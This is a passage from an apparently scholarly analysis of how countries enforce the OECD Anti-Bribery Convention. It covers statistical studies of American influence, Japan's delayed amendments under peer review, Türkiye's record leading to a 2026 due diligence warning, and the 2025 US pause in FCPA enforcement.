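Kaczmarek and Newman tested American influence across the countries that first signed the Convention. They recorded when American authorities acted against a foreign defendant between 1998 and 2008, and when each country first enforced its own law. They then used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event in a given year depends on what has happened before. A country's odds of bringing its first case were about 21 times higher after an American case against one of its companies or citizens, with the country's other measured characteristics held constant.

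Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a country had a 2% chance of bringing its first case in a given year, odds 21 times higher would raise the chance to about 30%. In *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law*, Farrell (2012) concluded that many governments do not want to enforce their laws until the United States prosecutes their companies for them.

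Kaczmarek and Newman suggest three ways this could work. An American case may warn other companies of the risk, help domestic investigators get money and political support, or give opposition parties a scandal to use. France fits the second and third fairly well, since Alstom's plea gave deputies an argument for new powers.

But the estimate rests on very few events. According to *Transnational Legal Spillover?* (Acorn and Allen 2021), only ten of the original signatories apart from the United States had completed a case by the end of 2008. The study also ignored everything after a country's first case, so Hungary, which had brought many charges from one investigation, looked much like Germany, which went on enforcing almost every year. France would count as an enforcer from 2008, well before the Working Group complained that the country had hardly any results.

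Acorn and Allen repeated the test on 29 countries up to 2018, using official OECD records instead of the Transparency International reports the original study used. The American effect on a first case fell from about 21 times to 4.5 times. When they also included later cases, the effect on a first case fell to 2.9 times, and they found no clear effect on later ones.

They also added a measure of how much each country exported to corrupt places. A country that sells a lot to corrupt governments will probably have more bribery for both American and domestic prosecutors to find, so one set of cases can precede the other without causing it. With this measure included, the American effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but exposure to corrupt markets did predict enforcement. The published version, *Transnational Legal Spillover?* (Acorn and Allen 2024), reaches the same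 conclusion.

This weakens the American explanation but doesn't show that peer review was responsible. In Acorn and Allen's main model, the Phase 2 and Phase 3 reviews also had no clear effect. But the estimates are compatible with an American effect that multiplied the odds of a first case by anything from about 0.5 to 4.5, and with a Phase 2 effect that multiplied them by anything from 0.4 to more than 12. The model could therefore have missed a large effect of either kind.

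The model has two other limits. It counts years with a concluded case, so the Airbus settlement would count no more than a minor conviction, and the data end before that settlement. It also measures the effect of an American case only on the defendant's own country, so it would not detect whether the Siemens penalty frightened the French or Italian government into acting.

### What American prosecutors needed from other governments

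In Brewster's account, the Convention helped American prosecutors, and their work was not a substitute for it. Before the treaty, foreign governments often defended their companies, and American investigators had trouble getting evidence from abroad. The treaty made it harder for those governments to object and obliged them to help. The Siemens case depended on this cooperation, since German police had searched the company's offices and seized the files.

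The reviews helped by checking that each country had a usable law against foreign bribery, which many states need before they can help a foreign investigator. The Working Group has praised Germany's cooperation with other parties, and it has pressed France over its "blocking statute", which restricts the transfer of business information to foreign authorities. By 2024 the Group saw progress on that statute, but other French limits on legal assistance remained.

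It is hard to say how much of this would have happened under the treaty without reviews. Britain spent years insisting that its old laws already complied, which suggests that governments would not have passed adequate laws simply because they had promised to.

### The largest deals

Siemens and Airbus were both major employers, yet their own governments took hundreds of millions of euros or more from them. This is evidence against a strong version of the sceptics' argument that enforcement gives way once a deal is important enough to the state. German authorities have also pursued arms makers. In 2018 Airbus's German defence subsidiary agreed to pay €81 million in a case over the sale of fighter jets to Austria.

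A more modest version fits France quite well. For 16 years the government accepted criticism but did almost nothing to punish its large exporters. It began to punish them after American penalties had made inaction expensive, through settlements that kept the companies in business and most of the Airbus money in Europe. On this reading, American pressure brought France's national interest into line with the rule, so France did not have to put the rule above that interest. The result is also less secure because it depends on American enforcement, as the pause in that enforcement in 2025 showed.

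Most of the gaps that remain in both countries are ones a government could use to protect a sensitive deal. German prosecutors have to pursue individuals but can choose whether to pursue a company. In 2018 the Working Group wanted Germany to remove that choice or make it independent of ministers. In France, reforms to protect prosecutors from political influence were stalled in 2024. The French government had also not ruled out weighing economic or diplomatic interests when investigators ask it to declassify defence documents. It could therefore obstruct a case like BAE's by refusing to release the files, without ordering a prosecutor to stop.

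## Japan: slow legal change under repeated reviews

Japan is a fairer test than France or Britain of what reviews can achieve by themselves, because the reviewers there had less outside help. French deputies could point to years of American fines on French companies when they changed the law, and the BAE scandal made bribery law a central political question in Britain, but no scandal did so in Japan. Japan made foreign bribery a crime in 1998, and the Working Group first examined the law in 1999. Parliament tightened the law four times by 2006, then did not change the offence again until 2023.

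### Scandals and American settlements

Japan had some embarrassing cases. In 2009 a court convicted the engineering firm Pacific Consultants International and four people of bribing Vietnamese officials over a project partly paid for by Japanese aid, and Japan briefly suspended new aid loans to Vietnam. In 2015 Japan Transportation Consultants (JTC) and three executives admitted bribery over railway projects in Vietnam, Indonesia and Uzbekistan, which Japanese aid had also financed. The government excluded JTC from aid contracts for three years. Neither case led parliament to change the offence.

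American authorities had punished much larger Japanese companies. JGC, Technip's partner in a Nigerian gas project, paid $219 million in 2011. Marubeni paid $55 million over the same project in 2012, and another $88 million in 2014 over an Indonesian power station contract it had helped Alstom win. Hitachi paid $19 million in 2015, and Panasonic and its American subsidiary paid about $280 million in 2018. Japanese courts have fined only four companies for foreign bribery, a total of ¥185 million, or roughly $1.4 million. The OECD's *Phase 4 Report on Japan* (2019) noted that none of the *keiretsu*, the groups of linked companies that dominate Japanese industry, had been convicted of foreign bribery in Japan, although several faced allegations.

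The timing makes the American cases a weak explanation for Japan's laws. Japan convicted its first defendants in 2007, four years before JGC settled, and it did not raise its penalties during the run of settlements from 2011 to 2018. But Japanese businesspeople told the OECD's examiners that companies focused more on American and British law because the fines were higher. American prosecutors therefore probably influenced Japanese companies more than they influenced Japanese legislators.

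### Early changes, and the 2016 mission

Under the original law, an individual faced up to three years in prison or a fine of ¥3 million, and prosecutors had three years to bring charges. The law also did not cover bribes that Japanese citizens paid entirely abroad. Prosecutors ended four early investigations mainly for that reason.

Japan's parliament removed an exemption and widened the definition of a foreign official in 2001, extended the law to citizens' conduct abroad in 2004, and raised the penalties for individuals in 2005. The longer maximum prison term also extended the time limit for prosecuting individuals from three years to five, and a 2006 change did the same for companies. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which administers the law, later described these amendments as responses to the reviews, although it attributed the 2004 change to what other parties to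 the convention were doing.

The Working Group was less satisfied with enforcement. It repeated its review of Japan, and the OECD's *Phase 2bis Report* (2006) concluded that the authorities "have still not made adequate efforts" to investigate and prosecute foreign bribery.

The law on confiscation took longer to change. Japanese courts could not confiscate the profits of foreign bribery, and in its Phase 3 review of December 2011 the group called on Japan to fix this urgently, according to *Serious Concerns Remain over Japan's Enforcement of Foreign Bribery Law*, its announcement of the results. Over the next five years the group wrote to ministers three times, sent a technical mission and issued a public statement.

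On 29 and 30 June 2016 a high-level mission went to Tokyo to meet officials from three ministries, the police and the tax agency. It pressed for the confiscation law and for a plan to organise police and prosecutors. The group's chair, Drago Kos, warned that Japan's failures would "negatively affect other countries' efforts". This argument fits the exporters' dilemma well. According to the OECD's *Japan must make fighting international bribery a priority* (2016), Japanese officials expressed their commitment and explained what Japan had done so far.

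A year later, in June 2017, parliament allowed courts to confiscate the proceeds of foreign bribery and made it a crime to launder them. The change was part of a much larger and bitterly disputed act on organised crime, which the government said it needed in order to join the UN convention on the subject. That convention also calls for broad laws against money laundering, so Japan might well have closed the gap that year without the Working Group. The mission probably helped to keep foreign bribery on the list of things to fix, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

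### From refusal to the 2023 amendment

The next set of changes gives much better evidence. In June 2019 the Working Group made 51 recommendations and prioritized four: higher fines for individuals, higher fines for companies, more time to prosecute, and jurisdiction over Japanese companies whose foreign employees pay bribes abroad.

METI convened a study group in January 2020. Most of its members were cautious about changing the law, partly because they thought Japan already complied with the Convention. The government accepted this view. According to the OECD's *Phase 4 Two-Year Follow-Up Report* (2021), the Working Group's chair wrote to four ministers after Japan's July 2020 progress report but had received no official reply by October 2021. By then Japan had fully implemented seven recommendations, none of them a priority. The reviewers saw "no further prospect for implementation" of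 the request that Japan allow more time to prosecute.

The group responded by inviting Japan's ambassador to a meeting, preparing a public statement and going ahead with a technical mission. It also asked for another report in March 2022.

In August 2022 METI started again with a new panel of seven, including representatives of Japan's main business federation and its trading companies. The panel was to decide how to change the law in response to the four priority recommendations. Its draft *Report on Strengthening Disciplinary Rules for the Crime of Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (2022), finished that December, recommended legislation on all four. Parliament passed the amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act in June 2023, and it took effect in April 2024.

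| | 1998 law | After the 2005 and 2006 changes | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine for individuals | ¥3 million | ¥5 million | ¥30 million |
| Maximum fine for companies | ¥300 million | ¥300 million | ¥1 billion |
| Time to bring charges | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The panel named the Working Group's recommendations as its reason for acting. It also noted that the group could issue a due diligence warning against a country that failed to respond, and cited recent promises by the G20 and by members of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a US-led trade initiative. It did not mention the American settlements. The ministry had rejected the same recommendations the year before, which makes it less likely that it was exaggerating outside pressure to get a bill through. Of the cases so far, this is the clearest in which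 the reviews changed a law.

The panel also drew some of its arguments from the reviews. It used the published reports on the 18 other countries that had finished Phase 4 to compare penalties, and found that 15 of them gave prosecutors more time to charge individuals than Japan did. It also compared foreign bribery with other Japanese economic crimes, such as the theft of trade secrets, for which parliament had already raised the penalties, so higher maximum penalties for foreign bribery fitted easily into Japanese law.

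Japan resisted two changes that the Working Group had said it would prefer. The panel opposed linking fines to the size of the bribe or the profit, because it was unsure how courts would calculate an illegal profit and because few Japanese laws set fines that way. It also opposed pausing the limitation period during an investigation. The new maximum fine for companies is the highest in Japanese criminal law, but it is less than a quarter of the ¥4.2 billion that JTC's Vietnamese contracts were worth.

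The new rule on foreign employees also has a gap. It covers people who work directly for a Japanese company, but not a foreign employee of an overseas subsidiary who bribes without help from anyone at the parent. The study group had argued in 2020 that such bribery would probably involve a Japanese citizen or someone based in Japan anyway. Large exporters often work through subsidiaries, so the gap could matter.

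The waiting times varied a great deal:

| Request | When the group made it | Japan's answer before the change | Law passed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscation of proceeds | By December 2011 | Reported on its efforts | June 2017 | At least 5½ years |
| Higher fines for individuals | December 2011 | Penalties already heavier than for domestic bribery | June 2023 | 11½ years |
| Higher fines for companies | Priority in June 2019 | Study group majority saw no need | June 2023 | 4 years |
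| More time to prosecute | Further extension urged in June 2019 | Refused in 2021 | June 2023 | 4 years |
| Jurisdiction when foreign employees bribe | Under scrutiny from 2005, priority in 2019 | Study group reached no consensus | June 2023 | About 18 years |

In March 2023 the Working Group welcomed Japan's progress on the four priorities, according to the OECD (2023).

### Why prosecutions stayed rare

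Japan had concluded two foreign bribery cases by the end of 2011, five by June 2019 and six by July 2021. The 2019 reviewers knew of 46 allegations against Japanese companies and citizens in twenty years, and Japan had investigated 30 of them. Germany had uncovered and investigated 121 cases in about six years.

METI (2025) gives a higher total of 12 cases by November 2022, but four of them concerned small payments or promises to embassy or consular staff in Japan, the largest worth ¥200,000. The Working Group had already excluded three cases, evidently the consular ones, because they fell outside Article 1 of the Convention.

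The sentences were light too. Courts suspended every prison term on METI's list. The largest fine on a company was JTC's ¥90 million, 30% of the maximum at the time and about 2% of the value of its Vietnamese contracts. No individual on the list paid more than ¥1 million, a fifth of the old maximum. Since courts never came close to the old limits, raising them may not change much in practice.

The time limits obstructed ten cases between the 2011 and 2019 reviews, and in four of these the time ran out after an investigation had started. In 2013 a former executive of the car-parts maker Futaba was convicted of bribing a Chinese official with cash and a handbag, but prosecutors had run out of time to charge the company. They could still charge the executive only because a stay abroad had paused the time limit for a year.

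The reviews seem to have prompted investigations. The Working Group supplied half of the 46 allegations. Prosecutors had started 11 of the 12 investigations open in June 2019 either just before the review or after the examiners' visit, although some of the allegations had been on the group's list for years. But in the nine cases that came from that list, prosecutors had only asked the officials' countries for help. Japan's first convictions, in 2007, also came soon after the repeat review and concerned a set of golf clubs worth about ¥800,000 for Philippine officials.

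Japan found it easier to reorganise its police and prosecutors than to change how they worked. In December 2013 the group asked Japan for a plan to organise them. Four months later, according to the OECD (2014), Japan gave specialised staff to its three largest district prosecutors' offices and to every prefectural police force. Yet by 2019 the reviewers knew of only one foreign bribery investigation since 2011 that had involved the police, and it had started before the plan. In 2021 Japan reported that police had done the preliminary work in all four of its newest investigations.

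Government ministries also had a lot of influence over cases. The Ministry of Justice sometimes checked allegations before prosecutors opened an investigation, which it had never done for other crimes, and this may have contributed to delays of one to nine years. METI, whose job includes promoting Japanese industry, advised police and prosecutors on what the offence covered. The reviewers found no proof that either ministry had protected an exporter, but they worried that the arrangement could let considerations that Article 5 forbids influence cases. In 2021 Japan replied that its prosecutors were independent in law and in practice, and it made no changes.

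Since 2018 prosecutors have also been able to offer leniency in return for evidence. They first used this power in a foreign bribery case against three former executives of Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems, over a payment to a Thai official. The company had reported the matter itself and supplied the evidence, and it avoided both prosecution and confiscation, whereas the French settlements require the company to pay.

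By September 2025 Japan had no cases under the new penalties. That is not surprising, since they apply only to bribes paid after April 2024, but METI's list contains no judgment of any kind after November 2022. The ministry has also set conditions for discussing further reform, such as a number of cases with fines near the new maximum, or many that prosecutors dropped because the time limit had passed. Neither condition can be met without cases, and the ministry suggested that Japan keep waiting for them to accumulate. METI expects the next full review to begin in 2028.

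## Türkiye: two decades of criticism and the 2026 warning to business

On 9 July 2026 the Working Group issued a due diligence warning against Türkiye, the measure that Japan's panel had mentioned in 2022. Türkiye joined the Convention in 2000, and its law against foreign bribery took effect in January 2003, according to the OECD's *Türkiye*, a page that lists the country's reviews. Türkiye has never convicted anyone under that law. Yet in 2010 the group believed that Türkiye had put almost everything right.

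### Quick progress, 2007 to 2010

The Phase 2 review of December 2007 was critical of Türkiye, which had repealed the criminal liability of companies for foreign bribery in 2005 and replaced it with "security measures" that fell short of the Convention. Türkiye had also taken two years to act on allegations that 139 Turkish companies made illicit payments to the Iraqi government under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme. Only one company came to meet the examiners. The group asked for another visit within a year and told Türkiye to make companies liable again, enforce the law and stop letting off people who reported their own bribes (OECD, 2008).

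The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in its *Press Release Regarding the Meeting of the Working Group on Bribery* (2008) that Türkiye attached great importance to the Convention, had amended its laws in 2003 and 2005 to comply with it, and was still revising them.

In this case the government did what it promised. When the examiners came back in January 2009, they met 25 Turkish companies and 14 business associations. A bill on company liability was already before parliament. Parliament's justice committee asked the examiners for written comments and adopted some of them, according to the OECD's *Turkey* (2009). *Turkey* called the repeat review "largely a success". Parliament passed the law on 26 June 2009, eight days after the group adopted that report.

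The examiners also learned more about a case that Turkish prosecutors had dropped. The prosecutors had believed that the suspects, directors of a Turkish company's foreign subsidiary, were not Turkish. But a foreign court had already convicted two of them of fraudulently taking state property, and its order identified them as Turkish nationals. Prosecutors reopened the investigation in February 2008.

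Türkiye had a second reason to act because it was negotiating to join the European Union, and several chapters of those negotiations covered corruption. The official explanation of the 2009 bill cited both the negotiations and Türkiye's obligations to the OECD. The group's requests therefore coincided with the government's bid for EU membership, which it wanted much more than a good report.

In March 2010 the group found that Türkiye had fully implemented every recommendation except one on company audits. OECD's *Turkey* (2010) listed new protection for whistleblowers among the achievements, and stated that courts could now hold a company liable without first convicting an employee. The group later withdrew both judgments:

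| | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company liability without convicting a person | In place | Law needs clarifying | Still ambiguous | Amendments in draft |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Adopted | Not implemented | Unmet "for 17 years" | No draft law |
| Investigations | Three open | One stalled, one apparently closed | Most allegations never investigated | No new ones |

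The 2024 figure of 17 years is counted from the 2007 Phase 2 review and doesn't take into account the full marks Türkiye received in 2010. The group had some grounds for changing its mind, because it had said in 2010 that it would assess the new company law in Phase 3, and its standards had risen with the 2009 Recommendation. But it gave the good marks before any court had applied the law to a company, and then didn't carry out the next full review until 2014.

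### Requests and promises, 2014 to 2022

Ten allegations of foreign bribery came to light between 2003 and the Phase 3 review. Türkiye had taken limited steps in six of them. One ended in an acquittal, three closed because foreign authorities did not supply enough evidence, and two were waiting for help from abroad. Turkish authorities had done nothing about two others and had not heard of the last two, although Turkish and foreign newspapers had reported them.

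The group adopted its report in October 2014 and gave Türkiye a year to report on four subjects: finding and investigating bribery, fixing the law on companies, keeping politics out of prosecutions, and protecting whistleblowers. OECD (2014) lists Sweden and Russia as the lead examiners, though Russia was poorly placed to judge the independence of another country's prosecutors.

In its follow-up, which the group assessed in May 2017, Türkiye made some serious legal arguments. The group wanted the law to specify that state-owned companies could be liable. Türkiye answered that the law already covered them, because its highest civil court had ruled in 2006 that they were traders under private law. The group also wanted the law to make clear that a company could be fined without an individual being convicted. Türkiye pointed out that parliament's justice committee had removed the word "conviction"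 from the bill in 2009 for this purpose. This was a good argument, especially as the group had read the law the same way in 2010. But no court had used the law against a company, so nobody could show that judges agreed.

Other parts of the reply were weaker. The Ministry of Justice had issued a binding circular on international corruption cases, but one of its main paragraphs seemed to define foreign bribery as foreign companies bribing Turkish officials, rather than Turkish companies bribing foreign officials. OECD's *Turkey* (2017) found that Türkiye had implemented three of the 27 recommendations fully, 12 partially and 12 not at all.

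After the attempted coup of July 2016, the authorities removed more than 4,000 judges and prosecutors, according to *Turkey has ‘systematically failed to detect foreign bribery’* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an organization critical of the government. Türkiye told the Working Group that the suspensions were lawful under the state of emergency and protected the impartiality of the courts. The group replied that people might see them as attempts to influence prosecutors. It also doubted that training judges and prosecutors could achieve much if so many of them then lost their posts.

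In March 2019 the group threatened to send a high-level mission to Ankara in 2020 unless Türkiye took concrete action by October (statement reprinted in Modern Diplomacy, *Turkey's foreign bribery enforcement framework needs to be urgently strengthened*, 2019). Türkiye again cited the court ruling on state-owned companies (OECD, 2019).

The mission took place by video on 21 and 22 June 2021. The group's chair and delegates from six countries, including Germany and the United States, spoke to five ministries, Ankara's chief prosecutor's office, the council that appoints judges, and parliament's justice committee. According to Turkish Minute's *OECD urges Turkey to implement reforms to boost fight against foreign bribery*, the delegation told Türkiye to look for cases itself instead of waiting for foreign requests for help, and raised the reassignment of judges and police in 2014 and 2016.

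The group followed with a public statement in November 2022. According to the OECD, Türkiye had by then announced measures on state-owned companies and whistleblowers three times without taking any concrete step. The group asked for a report by March 2023 and said it might then adopt further measures.

### From Phase 4 to the warning

Some of the pressure worked. By June 2024, when the group finished its Phase 4 review, Türkiye had substantially raised the fines for companies and made state-owned companies liable, after years of arguing that they were already liable. It had also improved its rules on helping foreign investigators and required staff at the foreign ministry and the export credit agency to take training on foreign bribery. The company reforms came nearly ten years after the group requested them, but less than two years after the public statement.

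OECD (2024) was much harsher about enforcement. No person or company had ever been held liable in Türkiye for bribing a foreign official, while Turkish firms were expanding in defence, construction and other risky sectors. Of 23 known allegations, the authorities had never investigated 15 and had closed six without charges. The other two had ended in acquittals. The group made 71 recommendations, including that Türkiye give foreign bribery cases to a specific prosecutors' unit, protect judges and prosecutors from improper influence, pass a whistleblower law and adopt a national strategy.

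Two years later Türkiye had implemented 10 of them fully, 12 partially and 49 not at all. The fullest account of this follow-up is the Middle East Forum's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Slams Turkey’s Lack of Foreign Bribery*, by Abdullah Bozkurt, a Turkish journalist in Sweden who strongly opposes Türkiye's government. Samanyolu Haber's *OECD raporu* (2026), which summarises a column by the journalist Çiğdem Toker, gives the same counts and adds that the Working Group called Türkiye's record "abysmal".

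Türkiye's answers in 2026 mostly described future steps. It had drafted amendments on company liability but gave no date for passing them. It mentioned a possible analysis and action plan on the council that appoints judges, but these might not appear until 2028. The foreign ministry had told embassies to watch the local press for allegations against Turkish companies. The embassies reported none, but the Working Group found three.

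Türkiye also declined to say what its prosecutors were doing, but promised the information once it had chosen the special unit. The group called this "unacceptable", since the Convention requires investigations whether or not a unit exists, and concluded that there had been no investigations. The group inferred this from Türkiye's silence, but a government with an investigation to report would have had good reason to mention it.

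Türkiye left 69% of its recommendations undone, but that alone does not explain the warning, since Denmark left 67% undone two years after its own review and received an invitation for its ambassador instead. Türkiye differed in that it had no convictions, it refused to discuss cases, and the requests made of it were older.

### What the warning asks for

The OECD statement lists five failings. Türkiye's corporate liability law has gaps, including on false accounting, confiscation, companies that take over a guilty firm, and the need to convict an individual first. Courts cannot fine individuals for foreign bribery, which is also true in Italy. The authorities are bad at detecting allegations, partly because whistleblowers have no protection. They have made "no meaningful efforts" to investigate and prosecute the allegations they know of. The country also has no strategy against foreign bribery.

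Because of these failings, the group warns that Turkish companies "may necessitate increased due diligence" by their commercial partners, multilateral development banks, the group's member countries and other jurisdictions. That would mean extra checks before signing a contract, for example on who owns a company, which agents it pays and whether anyone has accused it of bribery.

The warning does not oblige anyone to make those checks. The accompanying fact sheet says only that companies' counterparties "may consider" whether the checks are justified. It sets no standard for them and does not tell anyone to stop lending or buying. The warning lasts until the group decides that Türkiye has effectively addressed the problems. The group must then explain publicly why it is withdrawing the warning.

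The group called the step "exceptional", and *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings* (Boguslawski, 2026) calls it "rare". It is unclear from these descriptions whether any country had received such a warning before. Britain was only threatened with one, in 2008.

### Who would pay

The 2026 warning is meant to cost Turkish companies money so that they ask their own government for reform, whereas the earlier measures mostly embarrassed officials.

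Extra checks could outweigh the gain from a bribe even if they cost each company little. In the invented contract, a government gained 30 by tolerating a bribe. Suppose ten of its companies each bid for a different contract abroad, and bribery matters in only one. If extra checks cost each bidder a little more than 3, in delay, lawyers' fees or lost chances, the country as a whole loses more than the 30 it gained. Nine of the ten bidders would lose out because of a bribe that did nothing for them, which gives them a reason to complain to the government in Ankara.

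However, an honest company has an easier option, which is to show a bank its own compliance programme and get the loan. It then has less reason to care what Turkish law says. The checks also depend on the buyer, since a minister who wants a bribe will not ask bidders to prove that they don't pay bribes. A Turkish builder working for such a minister with money from a Turkish bank might hardly notice the warning, whereas one that needs a development bank's loan or a German partner could lose work. Türkiye has many companies of the second kind, since the European Union took 42% of its exports in 2013. But the group is most worried about defence and construction in corrupt countries, where the warning probably has the least effect.

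Five months is too short to judge the results. Large projects often take longer than that to go from tender to signature, and a bank that turns down a Turkish borrower has no reason to announce why. Member governments could make the effect easier to see by telling their export credit agencies to apply the warning, because those agencies answer to the same states that approved it. Türk Eximbank, the Turkish agency, looks closely at applicants' anti-bribery programmes mainly when a company is already under investigation or responsible for bribery, according to the Middle East Forum. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery had asked it to consider them more generally.

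Foreign prosecutors are a more direct threat to Turkish exporters. In New York, prosecutors allege that a former Goldman Sachs banker and executives of the Turkish energy company Aksa Enerji took part in bribing Ghanaian officials over a power station between 2014 and 2017. They say at least $700,000 went to officials or was set aside for them. The banker was extradited to the United States in July 2024. If the allegations are true, the evidence included transfers from Türkiye, and Turkish prosecutors could have looked for those transfers themselves.

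### The money laundering list

Türkiye has responded better to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and also reviews countries. Türkiye was on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring because of weaknesses in their systems from 2021 to 2024.

In September 2026 the FATF rated Türkiye compliant or largely compliant with 38 of its 40 recommendations. The finance ministry quickly said there was no risk of a return to the gray list, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. Türkiye's results in practice were weaker, with a "substantial" rating in three of 11 areas and a "moderate" rating in the other eight. The FATF wanted more done on tracing money across borders, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye strengthens fight against money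 laundering, FATF says* (2026).

The grey list and the due diligence warning are both meant to influence a government through the people who do business with its country. Neither is a court order or a trade sanction, but the grey list has more legal force because of the rules around it. Banks generally have a legal duty to check customers for money laundering, so the list informs checks they must already make. A company considering a Turkish partner may have good reasons to worry about bribery, including its own liability under laws such as the Bribery Act, but the Working Group's warning gives it no new duty.

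The grey list is published regularly, and banks know how to interpret it. The Working Group's warning, by contrast, is an unusual measure against one country, and the fact sheet states explicitly that it does not rank Türkiye against other parties. This spares the group a dispute over rankings, but it gives a bank in Frankfurt no way to compare a Turkish borrower with, say, a Hungarian one.

Türkiye's record with the FATF does not prove that a stronger list would have fixed its record on bribery. Rules on reporting suspicious payments mostly burden banks, whereas an investigation into how a contractor won a motorway abroad could reach people close to the government.

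### Too little pressure, or the wrong country?

One explanation for the long failure is that the group was too patient. Companies and ministers had plenty of time to learn that a missed deadline led to another. Türkiye moved fast in 2008 and 2009, when it faced a repeat visit and wanted to join the European Union, and again after the public statement of 2022. In between, the group waited more than four years after 2010 before its next full review, and more than two years between threatening a mission and holding it. The warning to business came almost 12 years after Phase 3.

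The other explanation is that no reviewers could have persuaded this government to let prosecutors work freely. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that police and prosecutors who investigated corruption around the government in 2013 were later jailed. The government blamed both that investigation and the 2016 coup attempt on "FETÖ", its name for a political rival's followers, whom it treats as terrorists. According to an analysis of the Phase 4 report in the National Law Review, prosecutors have learned to expect the same accusation if they pursue corruption. On this explanation, a request from the OECD's reviewers will not get them to open a case against a well-connected exporter.

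Euronews' *GRECO* (2026) reported in September that Türkiye had also yet to carry out most of the recommendations of GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group. OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that Türkiye met 56% of the criteria for rules on officials' conflicts of interest, against an OECD average of 80%, and none of the criteria for practice, against an average of 45%.

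Patience explains the delays in legislation fairly well. Higher fines and liability for state-owned companies threatened nobody as long as no one enforced them, and Türkiye adopted both once the criticism became stronger. A whistleblower law fits this explanation less well, because insiders could use it to expose people at home as well as abroad. The second explanation accounts much better for the missing prosecutions. More pressure in 2015 might have brought the company reforms forward by several years, but it is hard to see how it would have protected a prosecutor after July 2016.

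Türkiye must report on several priority reforms in December 2026 and could offer the draft amendments and the new prosecutors' unit as proof of progress. In 2010, the group accepted a new law and a few open investigations as sufficient. If it lifts the warning on similar evidence, Turkish companies will regain normal access to partners and lenders before any of them has faced a Turkish court for bribery abroad.

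## United States: when the leading enforcer paused its own law

US officials were part of the delegation that told Türkiye in June 2021 to look for its own bribery cases. The United States had been bringing such cases since the late 1970s, but on 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American prosecutors to stop opening new ones. The Working Group, which for 25 years had mostly dealt with governments that were slow to start enforcing, now had to respond to a pause by the country that had enforced most.

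### The record before 2025

Bonucci and Daniel write that the Convention's enforcement rested on "an unstated assumption" that one party would set the pace for the rest. The United States was that party, and by Brewster's count it averaged about 21 FCPA cases a year from 1997 to 2016.

The group adopted its last full review of the United States in October 2020. It praised the American role in enforcing the law and helping other countries, according to Mondaq's *OECD Working Group Commends US Efforts To Improve FCPA Enforcement*. It asked the authorities to keep data on how cases came to light and to publish whether they had extended or ended settlements with companies. It also wanted them to consider more protection for whistleblowers at companies without publicly traded shares, and to apply money laundering rules to lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies. In its follow-up two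 years later, the group found that large cases against companies had confirmed the "leading enforcement role" of the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (OECD, 2022).

None of these requests concerned the president's power to halt cases, although the group had questioned a British minister's power over the head of the Serious Fraud Office as early as 2008. The long US record of prosecutions probably made the question seem hypothetical.

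### The order and the guidelines

Trump's order barred the Justice Department from starting FCPA investigations or cases for 180 days, according to Drew, Segall and Sawyer (2026). During that time the department was to review its open cases and write new guidelines. Congress had not changed the law, so companies that paid bribes were still committing a crime.

The pause ended after about four months. In guidelines issued on 9 June 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to concentrate on four kinds of case. Just Security's *A Year Later*, an article by a former US anti-corruption coordinator, lists them as cases that involve drug cartels or other international criminal organisations, cause direct economic harm to identifiable American companies, threaten national security, or contain clear evidence that individuals acted corruptly.

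The administration argued that prosecutors had stretched the law too far and that it handicapped American companies abroad, which it also presented as a security problem. JD Supra's *DOJ resumes FCPA enforcement with new guidelines* reports that, according to the guidelines, national security depends partly on American companies "gaining strategic business advantages" in critical minerals, deep-water ports and other infrastructure.

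The complaint that the FCPA handicaps American companies has some basis. In the invented contract, a state that enforces its law while its rival tolerates bribery ends up with nothing. Some parties to the Convention have never reported a sanction, and China and India have not joined it. But the FCPA also restrains many foreign competitors, which had paid most of the largest penalties by 2016, so suspending it relieved them too. Congress had already softened the law for exporters in 1988.

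### National economic interest

Article 5 of the Convention forbids national economic interest from influencing investigations and prosecutions. When Britain dropped the BAE case, its prosecutors insisted that they had not weighed such interests. The American order cites economic interests in its title, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement to Further American Economic and National Security*. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) contrasts the guidelines with Article 5 and notes that the Justice Department had not generally considered economic interests or national security when deciding whether to bring a case.

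A defender of the guidelines could reply that Article 5 leaves each country its ordinary rules on prosecution, and that every prosecutor's office has to choose among cases. Even the critical article in Just Security accepts that focusing limited resources is not a bad idea. Giving priority to cases that involve harm to American companies can also lead to more enforcement. When prosecutors defended their case against Carl Zaglin, the head of a Georgia company that had bribed Honduran officials to buy its police uniforms, they pointed out that American competitors had lost a fair chance at the contracts.

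But under that priority, a case ranks lower when an American company uses bribes to beat a German competitor, because no American company has suffered. The Convention nevertheless obliges the United States to punish this conduct. Article 5 makes no exception for economic considerations that favour prosecution in some cases, so the guidelines look hard to reconcile with it. The original order looks even harder to reconcile, since it stopped new cases of every kind for an openly economic reason.

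In response to the administration, Bonucci and Daniel argue that a state which relaxes enforcement to help its exporters invites every other state to do the same, and so restores the problem that the United States wanted the Convention to solve. Their argument describes the prisoner's dilemma persuasively, but it gives a government little reason to change course if it expects its rivals to keep enforcing anyway. That government would then be the state that collects 80 while the other gets nothing.

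### Cases dropped

The Justice Department's review ended about half of its active FCPA investigations, according to Just Security. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) reports that the department also released several companies early from settlements, including Albemarle, Stericycle, Honeywell and the Swiss engineering group ABB, and cut short the outside monitoring of Glencore, a Swiss commodities trader. Going easier on ABB and Glencore seems unlikely to help American exporters.

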